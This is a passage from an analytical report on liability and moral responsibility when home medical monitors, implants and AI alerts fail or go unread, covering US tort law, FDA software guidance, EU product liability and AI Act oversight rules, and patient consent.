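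Some states avoid this all-or-nothing rule by compensating for the lost chance itself. In 1983 Washington's supreme court let a family sue over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. A court that awarded damages in proportion to the loss would give the woman's family 35% of the full amount. This approach suits monitoring because delay usually makes survival less likely without ruling it out. Other states reject it, so the same unread alert could lead to a large award in one state and none in another.

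The manufacturer could be liable if the alert was late for a technical reason. For an approved ICD, *Riegel* would probably block that claim as well, unless the company had broken a federal requirement. The family would have a fairly strong claim for failure to warn if the device was cleared and the company hadn't told doctors about a limit on its transmissions.

Few court decisions deal with unread alerts from home monitors. In late 2025, Antoun and colleagues were still advising clinicians on what to do "until clearer case law emerges". The closest familiar cases involve test results that nobody followed up, and doctors often lose those cases. But a doctor who orders a test expects a result, while an alert can arrive at any hour from any of a thousand patients.

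### What "not an emergency service" achieves

Clinics and monitoring companies often tell patients that remote monitoring is not an emergency service. In law, this notice limits what the clinic has promised and makes it harder for a patient to claim that they relied on a quick response. It may also save lives if it leads someone with chest pain to call an ambulance instead of waiting to hear from the clinic.

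The notice can't excuse careless work within the service that was offered. If a nurse opened the woman's alert at two in the afternoon and closed it by mistake, the notice would be irrelevant. It also protects the clinic less if the clinic behaves differently in practice. If someone had phoned her after three earlier night-time alerts, she could reasonably have expected a fourth call, whatever the form said. A company that advertises "near real-time monitoring" for high-risk patients, as iRhythm did, undermines its own small print in the same way.

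Some notices go further and say that the patient gives up the right to sue for negligence. American courts often reject such terms in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required for admission, partly because a sick person has no real power to bargain. Buyers of a fitness gadget have more choice, so a court might enforce a waiver against them.

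The notice also works only if the patient knows there is an emergency. The woman felt nothing when her lead failed, so the instruction to "call an ambulance in an emergency" could not protect her. A better notice would state when staff read alerts and which faults she might not feel. The clinic could also have set her ICD to beep or vibrate for a serious fault, if the model allowed it.

### How jurors judge a clinician who overrules a machine

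Software records what it recommends, and a jury may see that record. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than a thousand American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with just over half if no AI was involved. The radiologist gained little protection if the AI had also missed the bleed.

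An AI can make a clinician's legal position worse when it disagrees, without helping much when it agrees. People who heard how often the AI raised false alarms tended to judge the clinician more leniently. This matters for monitoring because most alerts are false. In the Copenhagen trial, following every alert would have meant about 28 needless emergency dispatches for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. A jury that hears only about the arrest will probably judge the dispatcher too harshly, so the defence should present the false-alarm rate too.

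In an earlier experiment on treatment recommendations, which Kevin Tobia and colleagues published in 2021, mock jurors judged a doctor less harshly for following an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Participants in both experiments read short cases without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors, so the results are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts.

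If clinicians expect blame for every alert they overrule, they may start approving all of them, and their review would then stop no false alarms. Antoun and colleagues advise clinicians to record why they did or didn't follow an AI. This is sensible for a decision about an implant, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't stop to write an explanation. Antoun and colleagues also raise the possibility that failing to use a proven AI tool could one day count as negligence.

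### Which software the FDA regulates

The legal position also depends on whether software counts as a medical device. If it does, the maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it and must report serious injuries. If it doesn't, the maker is not subject to the FDA's device rules but also lacks the protection from state lawsuits that *Riegel* gave to approved devices.

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

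1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions as failing criterion 3, but the January 2026 version addresses urgency under criterion 4. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that this lack of time also increases automation bias.

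Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* likewise describes more ways to use software without it counting as a device, because the FDA removed urgency and automation from its discussion of criterion 3. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

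Part of the confusion came from the FDA's drafting. The January 6 version still contained a phrase about urgency under criterion 3. A commentary in the National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the phrase on January 29 and called the change a minor correction. In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that urgency no longer counts under criterion 3 but still counts under criterion 4.

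For monitoring, Covington and Cooley are right. Software has to meet all four criteria, so an urgent alert that fails the fourth is a device even if it passes the third. Most monitoring software also fails the first, because it analyses a stream of readings. The FDA's list of software that remains a device includes:

- a wearable that looks for signs of a heart attack
- an alarm for sepsis or stroke
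- software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that a patient is getting worse
- software that checks a glucose sensor every 30 minutes and notifies the clinician of possible low glucose
- software that uses daily readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure

Moving urgency to criterion 4 does have one practical effect, which makes the guidance stricter than it first appears. The FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Before, software had to offer a list of options to escape regulation. If urgency still belonged only to criterion 3, a maker of urgent software might argue that this leniency covered it too, but that argument fails with urgency under criterion 4. In the FDA's example, the leniency can apply to software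 that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not to software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The reasoning fits a sepsis alarm better than a heart failure prediction. A nurse usually has enough time to look up why the software predicted a hospital stay for heart failure, yet the FDA describes that prediction as supporting time-critical decisions. An agent such as Sentinel, which labels some home readings as emergencies, would very likely count as a device for the same reason. Software that advises patients or carers directly is still a device even when the decision isn't urgent, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

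A lawyer could quote the FDA's guidance in a negligence case, although it doesn't bind courts or even the FDA. If a hospital argues that a doctor had eight seconds to review an alarm and should have caught the mistake, the doctor can point out that the FDA considers such a review unrealistic.

### The new European rules on defective products

European Union law gives the man who received needless shocks a better chance of compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent. It contains no exception like the one in *Riegel* for devices that a regulator has approved.

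The directive covers products that go on sale or into service after December 8, 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9 as the deadline for countries to put it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't use the directive against a private company and must rely on existing law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. An ICD sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules. Because an implant can last ten years, the old rules will still cover many patients well into the 2030s, though a major modification to an older device could bring it under the new ones.

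A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a watch or a company's server. The manufacturer is also liable for a fault in a digital service that the product needs in order to work. If a product is designed to prevent harm, a court must take into account any failure to do so. This helps people who sue over a missed warning, because a fall detector that misses a fall has failed at its only purpose. But not every miss is a defect. Google's watch misses about one simulated cardiac arrest in three, and Google discloses this in its published instructions, which affects how much safety a wearer is entitled to expect.

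The man would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. The directive makes it easier to prove the defect and the link:

- If his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the device's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the device was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if he shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
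- If he proves the defect, and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes the link.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a link is likely.

According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a claimant who relies on the last rule doesn't have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Shocks from a cracked lead look like an obvious malfunction. Shocks for a very fast but harmless rhythm are a harder case, because every ICD sometimes delivers them by mistake and a court may decide that patients can't expect perfection.

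He could also claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, which matters because repeated shocks can leave people traumatised. If his model had a known fault, he might not need to prove that his own device had it. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and ICDs, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court may treat every device in a group as defective if the group has a potential defect.

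In Europe, companies can usually escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale. They can't if the cause was software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service under their control. A fault like the one at Philips, where someone disabled part of the analysis in the settings, could therefore make a manufacturer liable even if the original product was sound. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product.

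The woman's family would gain much less. If her ICD sent the alert correctly and nobody read it, the product worked. The nurse's reading of alerts is a service, not a product, so the family would have to prove under national law that the clinic was at fault. If a transmission fault and a careless clinic both contributed, the family could recover the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could not reduce its liability by blaming the clinic, but it could ask for a reduction if the woman herself had been at fault.

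A "not an emergency service" notice can't exclude a manufacturer's liability under the directive, because no contract can, but it may still influence what safety a patient could expect. Claimants have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Normally the right to compensation also ends after ten years. This ten-year limit could be a problem for claims over missed warnings, because a family may never find out that a device failed to send one.

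In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault by the people and organisations that use AI, including hospitals. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members are split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for the man's ICD, which the new directive already covers, but it fits the woman's case less well, because there an organisation received a correct alert and had nobody there to read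 it.

### The duty of human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI and how organisations use it, but does not itself provide for compensation. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, decide not to use it, and stop the system safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

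The Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the context and how independently the system works, so a person doesn't have to approve each action. For an implant that must treat within seconds, a physician who chooses the settings, reads the records and can switch off treatment could be enough. A conventional ICD may not fall under the Act, because it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, and the Act's definition of AI is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs. An ICD that used machine learning to classify rhythms would fall under it.

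EU law treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is the case for most monitoring software. The duties for this high-risk AI were due to start in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to August 2028. Software that sorts emergency calls or decides which patients get an ambulance first is high-risk under a separate list, and its duties start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Commission has also proposed moving most of the AI requirements for medical devices into medical device law, so the details may change again before 2028.

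Once the duties apply, they could help claimants. A developer that sold a monitoring system with no way to override it might be breaking a mandatory safety requirement. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court could then presume that the system was defective, and the manufacturer would have to show that it wasn't.

The Act would do less about the unread alert. It requires a hospital to choose competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but it sets no general staffing level and doesn't require anyone to be on duty at night. A clinic could train its nurse well and give her full authority to act, and the woman's alert could still go unopened until half past nine.

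## Moral responsibility and the patient's say

The family of the woman whose alert went unread until half past nine may have no legal claim against anyone, but they can still ask whether somebody did wrong. Some philosophers think that when a machine makes the mistake, there may be nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for this view comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

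1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a particular act of a machine that learns.
3. So when such an act does harm, nobody is to blame.

Matthias begins with ordinary products. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn.

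The first premise is right as long as it doesn't require too much foresight. Drunk drivers can't foresee whom they will hit, but we blame them because they could foresee the kind of accident they might cause. Ignorance is also no excuse for someone who should have known better, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) includes this condition.

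The second premise is true of some machines but false of the ICD that shocked a man six times while he was cooking. Engineers wrote its fixed rules and could work out exactly what it would do given the recording of his cracked lead. They couldn't know his lead would crack, but they knew that leads sometimes crack and that the resulting noise can resemble fibrillation. If the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame for the shocks, but only because nobody did anything wrong.

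The learned pulse detector in Google's watch is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because nobody can simply read the reason for a missed arrest from the model's weights. But Google's developers froze the model before testing it, so it doesn't keep learning as the lift does, and they know that it misses about one simulated arrest in three. People can control how often something goes wrong without controlling each case, so Matthias is too quick to dismiss such statistics on the grounds that they can't rule out an error in any one case. We can ask whether Google struck a reasonable balance between missed arrests and false calls, and whether it told wearers about it. If it did both, a missed arrest is a misfortune, like the failure of a drug that works for two patients in three.

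The premise is most plausible for an AI agent. Suppose an agent like Sentinel rates a low oxygen reading as routine, and the patient dies that night. The agent chose which parts of the record to look at, and it might have rated the same reading differently on another run, as Sentinel sometimes did. Its developers may never learn why it made the mistake. But someone decided that the agent could close readings without a second look. If simple fixed limits would have flagged the reading, as they flagged nearly all the urgent ones in Sentinel's test, the service had an easy way to catch the mistake and didn't use it.

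The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrow, covering mistakes that testing gave no sign of and that no reasonable backup would have caught. Many other apparent gaps have little to do with AI. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals something about the obligations health professionals already have. For example, if three physicians each leave an alert for the others, the problem is staffing, whatever software produced the alert.

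### Who should answer for the harm

One reply to Matthias, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who hand a task to a machine stay responsible for the result. This view works well for choosing, setting and maintaining a system. For example, whoever was in charge of checking the Philips monitoring service has to answer for its two-year fault, even if no one could have predicted which patients would suffer.

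The view works less well when many people shaped the result. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI that is usually more accurate rates it benign, so the radiologist defers, and the patient dies of cancer. The radiologist made the last decision but had a good reason to defer.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that the developer shares responsibility when its software's bad advice harms a patient. On their account, people are responsible for a harm if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that sells software to influence treatment does so freely and can foresee that bad advice may injure patients. Clinicians may be less free, since the hospital has paid for the software, their insurer may expect them to use it, and the patient may ask for it.

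Lang and colleagues want everyone involved to accept a share of responsibility in advance. Developers would take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing repeats, while hospitals and their staff would explain the system's conclusions to patients and make amends for harm. This division suits monitoring because it gives each party the work it is best placed to do. However, accepting a share is voluntary. Lang and colleagues think refusing is wrong but not blameworthy, which is unlikely to persuade a company that wants to avoid the expense. Hospitals could solve this by writing the duties into the purchase contract.

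In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener sees the difficulty as too many people being responsible, not too few. Kiener distinguishes having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who faultlessly kills a child. It would be callous for the driver to tell the parents that the death was just bad luck. The driver owes them an explanation and some acknowledgement of having caused it. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the same, and if several people contributed, each must answer.

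This suits the man with the cracked lead, who can ask the manufacturer why the ICD mistook noise for fibrillation and ask his clinic whether it saw any warning. Neither can simply refer him to the other. It fits missed warnings less well, because a watch that misses a cardiac arrest didn't cause it. Kiener's condition applies only if failing to prevent a death can count as causing it. Counting it that way seems fair when a service has promised to watch for the danger. The family also has to know there is something to ask about, and Philips didn't contact patients about its missed events, so some relatives may never ask.

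An explanation does not cover a patient's costs after an injury such as a broken hip. Matthias points out that taxes and insurance already cover some losses that are nobody's fault. A levy on device sales could similarly compensate people injured by an ICD, without requiring proof of fault. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* offers some support for charging manufacturers, since it recommends placing responsibility mainly on people who had control beforehand and expected to benefit. But patients also choose their devices and hope to benefit, so the rule has to distinguish seeking profit from trying to stay alive.

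### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had too little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the available readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had left them to guess at the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The FDA's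 label for the Philips fault, "use error", similarly puts the blame on the user.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that doctors may bear the liability for software they can't fully understand or control. In Britain, a patient will usually find it easier and cheaper to prove that a doctor was careless than that software was defective. They compare the doctor's position to that of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before impact. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares potential personal liability as a competing interest.

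An employer will often pay the damages, but clinicians who feel responsible for an injury can still suffer depression, anxiety or worse. Some already expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist says that if a doctor trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* worried that patients or families could sue them for responding too slowly to a risk score, and one imagined being off sick when a warning came in. These interviews show what clinicians fear but don't measure how often they are blamed or sued.

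Fear of blame can also change how staff treat patients. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person-Centred Practice*, spoke to 551 staff at ten Australian health services about alarms that sound when a patient gets out of a bed or chair. Staff felt compelled to use the alarms, partly because they feared liability if a patient fell. Yet an earlier meta-analysis found no significant reduction in falls from alarms alone. The study covered wards that already used many alarms, so staff elsewhere may feel less pressure. Some patients find the alarms reassuring, but others find them offensive or restrictive, and those patients are burdened partly to protect staff from blame.

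### How much control makes blame fair

It is unfair to blame reviewers for a failed check if they lacked the information, time, authority or manageable workload that a useful check requires. Whoever designed the job then bears more of the responsibility. The nurse who opened the woman's alert half an hour after starting work did nothing wrong, but a nurse who read it at nine and put it aside until after lunch would be to blame, at least for the delay.

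Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should be comfortable accepting liability for decisions in which they have "genuine understanding and agency". They suggest software that predicts the result of each treatment and lets the clinician and patient choose one. That would work well for deciding whether to start insulin, but in an emergency there may be no time to discuss the options.

A practical test of whether a nurse is to blame for missing a mistake is how often competent people catch the same one. Suppose a monitoring centre plants a wrong rating in simulated shifts for 100 nurses. If only 30 notice it, a nurse who misses a similar mistake at work has done what most colleagues would have done, and the centre should change the job. If 95 notice it, a miss calls for an explanation. But a careful nurse who meets 20 such mistakes a year will still miss one on average, so a single miss is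 weak evidence of carelessness.

### When a life is at stake

Someone might accept all this and still insist that a person must make any life-or-death decision, because a person can understand what a death would mean to the patient and the family, and can answer to them afterwards. On this view, leaving the decision to a machine fails to take the patient's life seriously, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

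Lang and colleagues give a related reason for caution. They follow the philosopher Christian List, who holds that we should tolerate new kinds of AI only if we can fill the responsibility gaps they create. They contrast his view with that of Simpson and Müller, who wrote about military AI and would accept a gap if the benefits were large enough.

The main objection to requiring a human decision is that people also die waiting for one. An ICD that needed a clinician's approval would save almost nobody from ventricular fibrillation. The earlier estimate was that the watch might save about 70 lives a year among a million wearers. If a person took two minutes to review each alert before the call, ten to fourteen of those lives would be lost. The review would spare dispatchers thousands of false calls, which may be a good enough reason for it, but anyone who insists on a human decision on principle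 has to justify the deaths too. Matthias notes a similar problem with insisting that an expert confirm every diagnosis by a machine designed for places that have no expert.

A defender of human control could reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A needless shock injures the patient, whereas a patient who waits too long for help dies of heart disease. This is a good reason to demand more certainty before a shock than before a phone call. But a clinic that has agreed to look after a patient isn't a bystander, and the patient accepted the ICD so that it would act in time.

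People decide in advance when an ICD may give a shock. This counts as human control only if somebody thinks about the settings, and many physicians seem to leave them at the factory defaults. People should make other decisions when they arise, such as whether to take a dying patient to hospital, because these depend on what the patient values and there is usually time to ask.

### What a patient agrees to

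Patients can't agree to each emergency response as it happens, so they have to agree beforehand. To do that properly, they need to know what the device will do without asking, how often it makes mistakes, who reads its alerts and when, and how to turn it off.

What patients expect can differ widely from what staff do. Bolt, Specker and Schermer (2023), in *Telemonitoring*, interviewed five patients and six professionals in the Netherlands about home monitoring for COVID-19 and pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. One patient with fibrosis felt reassured that people he trusted were there if he had a problem. But a lung specialist with more than 200 patients had turned the alarms off, because it was impossible to keep looking at them, and told patients to call if they were worried. That arrangement can be sensible, but patients who think someone is watching when nobody is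 have agreed to monitoring that isn't happening.

Agreement also has to be voluntary. Professionals suspected that some COVID-19 patients had felt social pressure to go home with a monitor, partly because the news showed happy patients recovering in their gardens, but the two COVID-19 patients did not report this. Smith and colleagues think that patients should ideally be able to refuse AI in their care, but that right gives them little choice if the only alternative is no monitoring.

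Patients should also have some say over how sensitive the device is. Someone who lives alone and dreads lying on the floor all night may accept a false alarm every week, while someone else may find one a month unbearable. If the alarm sounds only on the wearer's own phone, the wearer can reasonably choose. If it calls an ambulance, false alarms also burden other people, so the wearer's choice should have limits.

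Constant observation can be a burden even when no alarm sounds. For *Exploring the Role of Active Assisted Living in the Continuum of Care* (2023), Bin Noon, Hanjahanja-Phiri and colleagues held 18 interviews about home sensors for older people. One participant, whose organisation brings such technology into care, thought it was good that relatives could learn about falls and illnesses that the older person didn't want to mention. This may reassure a daughter, but her father no longer chooses what to tell her. He would keep more of that choice if the system showed her only alerts that he might need help. Sensors in a shared home may also record a spouse who never agreed to them.

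### Cancelling help and refusing it in advance

A watch can't distinguish between a wearer who cancels a call because nothing is wrong and one who needs help but doesn't want it. Adults who understand their situation are entitled to refuse an ambulance, even for a bad reason. But someone with very low blood sugar or too little oxygen may cancel the call because they are confused.

One solution is to ask people while they are well what the monitor should do if they cancel an alarm. A person with diabetes could choose a glucose level below which the monitor would message a neighbour even if they cancelled the alarm. Overriding the cancellation would then follow the person's own instructions. Without such instructions, a follow-up phone call is a reasonable compromise, because it is much easier to refuse than an ambulance crew at the door.

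Some people don't want to be resuscitated. Doctors had already withdrawn life support from the 82-year-old man who wore a smartwatch as he died in intensive care, so an automatic call for help would have been wrong even though his cardiac arrest was real. At home, an ambulance crew that doesn't know a patient has refused resuscitation will probably attempt it.

A written refusal of resuscitation doesn't change what a device does, so an ICD will keep giving shocks until a clinician turns them off. Some people would accept a brief shock but not a long resuscitation, so clinicians shouldn't assume that everyone who refuses chest compressions wants the shocks turned off. They need to ask about each separately, and again when the patient's health changes. A person who refuses resuscitation may still want fall detection, so it should be possible to turn off the loss-of-pulse feature alone.

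### Dementia

A countdown works only if the wearer understands the question on the screen. A person with dementia may cancel a call they need or ignore a prompt they don't understand. Neither response reliably shows whether they need help, so for most falls it makes more sense to alert a carer or an operator who can speak to them. The monitor should still report a suspected cardiac arrest directly to the emergency services, unless the person has refused resuscitation.

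Monitoring can also give people with dementia more of a voice. A participant interviewed by Bin Noon and colleagues described patients with both Parkinson's disease and dementia who can't remember when in the day they had trouble moving. Sensors could record those times, and a doctor could compare them with the medication schedule.

Consent is easiest to get early, while the person can still say which sensors they would accept and who may see the data. If they later keep pulling off a wristband, carers should treat that as an objection and look for something less intrusive, even if the person once signed a form. Relatives can help to interpret what the person wants, but they have their own interests. A bed alarm, for example, may be mainly for a daughter's peace of mind. That is a legitimate reason to consider one, but it shouldn't be mistaken for the patient's own wish.

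### Relatives as unpaid responders

Many home systems depend on someone nearby to respond. One Dutch professional told Bolt and colleagues that during the pandemic relatives became carers "from one day to the next" without anyone asking whether they wanted to. Relatives who had doubts could not always refuse. Bolt and colleagues did not interview any relatives, so this account of the relatives' position comes from a professional.

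Responding to alerts can go on for years. At the alert rate in the smartphone fall study, a son who answered every alert would be interrupted about 12 times a year, usually by a false alarm, and could never be sure of an undisturbed night. The system should add him as a contact only after he has said how often and at what hours he is willing to respond, and it should let him change his mind later.

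A relative who sleeps through an alert isn't to blame in the way a paid operator on duty would be. The operator accepted the job, has set hours and can hand over to a colleague. A company that relies on an unpaid relative with no backup is responsible for that design. Relying on relatives also leaves out patients who have none to call on. The Dutch professionals came to think that COVID-19 monitoring shouldn't start without someone at home to help. That is safer, but it excludes people who live alone unless the service pays someone to respond.

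### Whom patients want to decide

The three Dutch patients with pulmonary fibrosis liked monitoring themselves, and one had gained the confidence to take up an old hobby again. They wanted monitoring to supplement their quarterly appointments, not replace them, and preferred to discuss their results with a doctor in person. A patient recovering from COVID-19 sent in measurements every week and wanted someone to say whether their lungs were improving.

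These are modest wishes, and a clinic could meet most of them. But all three fibrosis patients were men aged 66 to 76, and at least one had helped to develop the system. Only five of Bin Noon and colleagues' 18 interviews were with potential users or their advocates. Both studies also concerned monitoring in general. A patient who wants his doctor to explain a graph may still be happy for a machine to restart his heart, so the studies are little guide to whether patients would want a person to approve an emergency response.

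A useful survey would have to describe the choice in terms of time and mistakes. It could ask wearers whether they want a watch to call an ambulance after 35 seconds, with about 100 false calls for each real one, or to wait for an operator's check. The check would stop most of the false calls, but about one in six of the people the watch could save would die. The survey should include people who live alone and people with heart disease, who are most at risk from a delay, as well as the dispatchers who would answer the calls.
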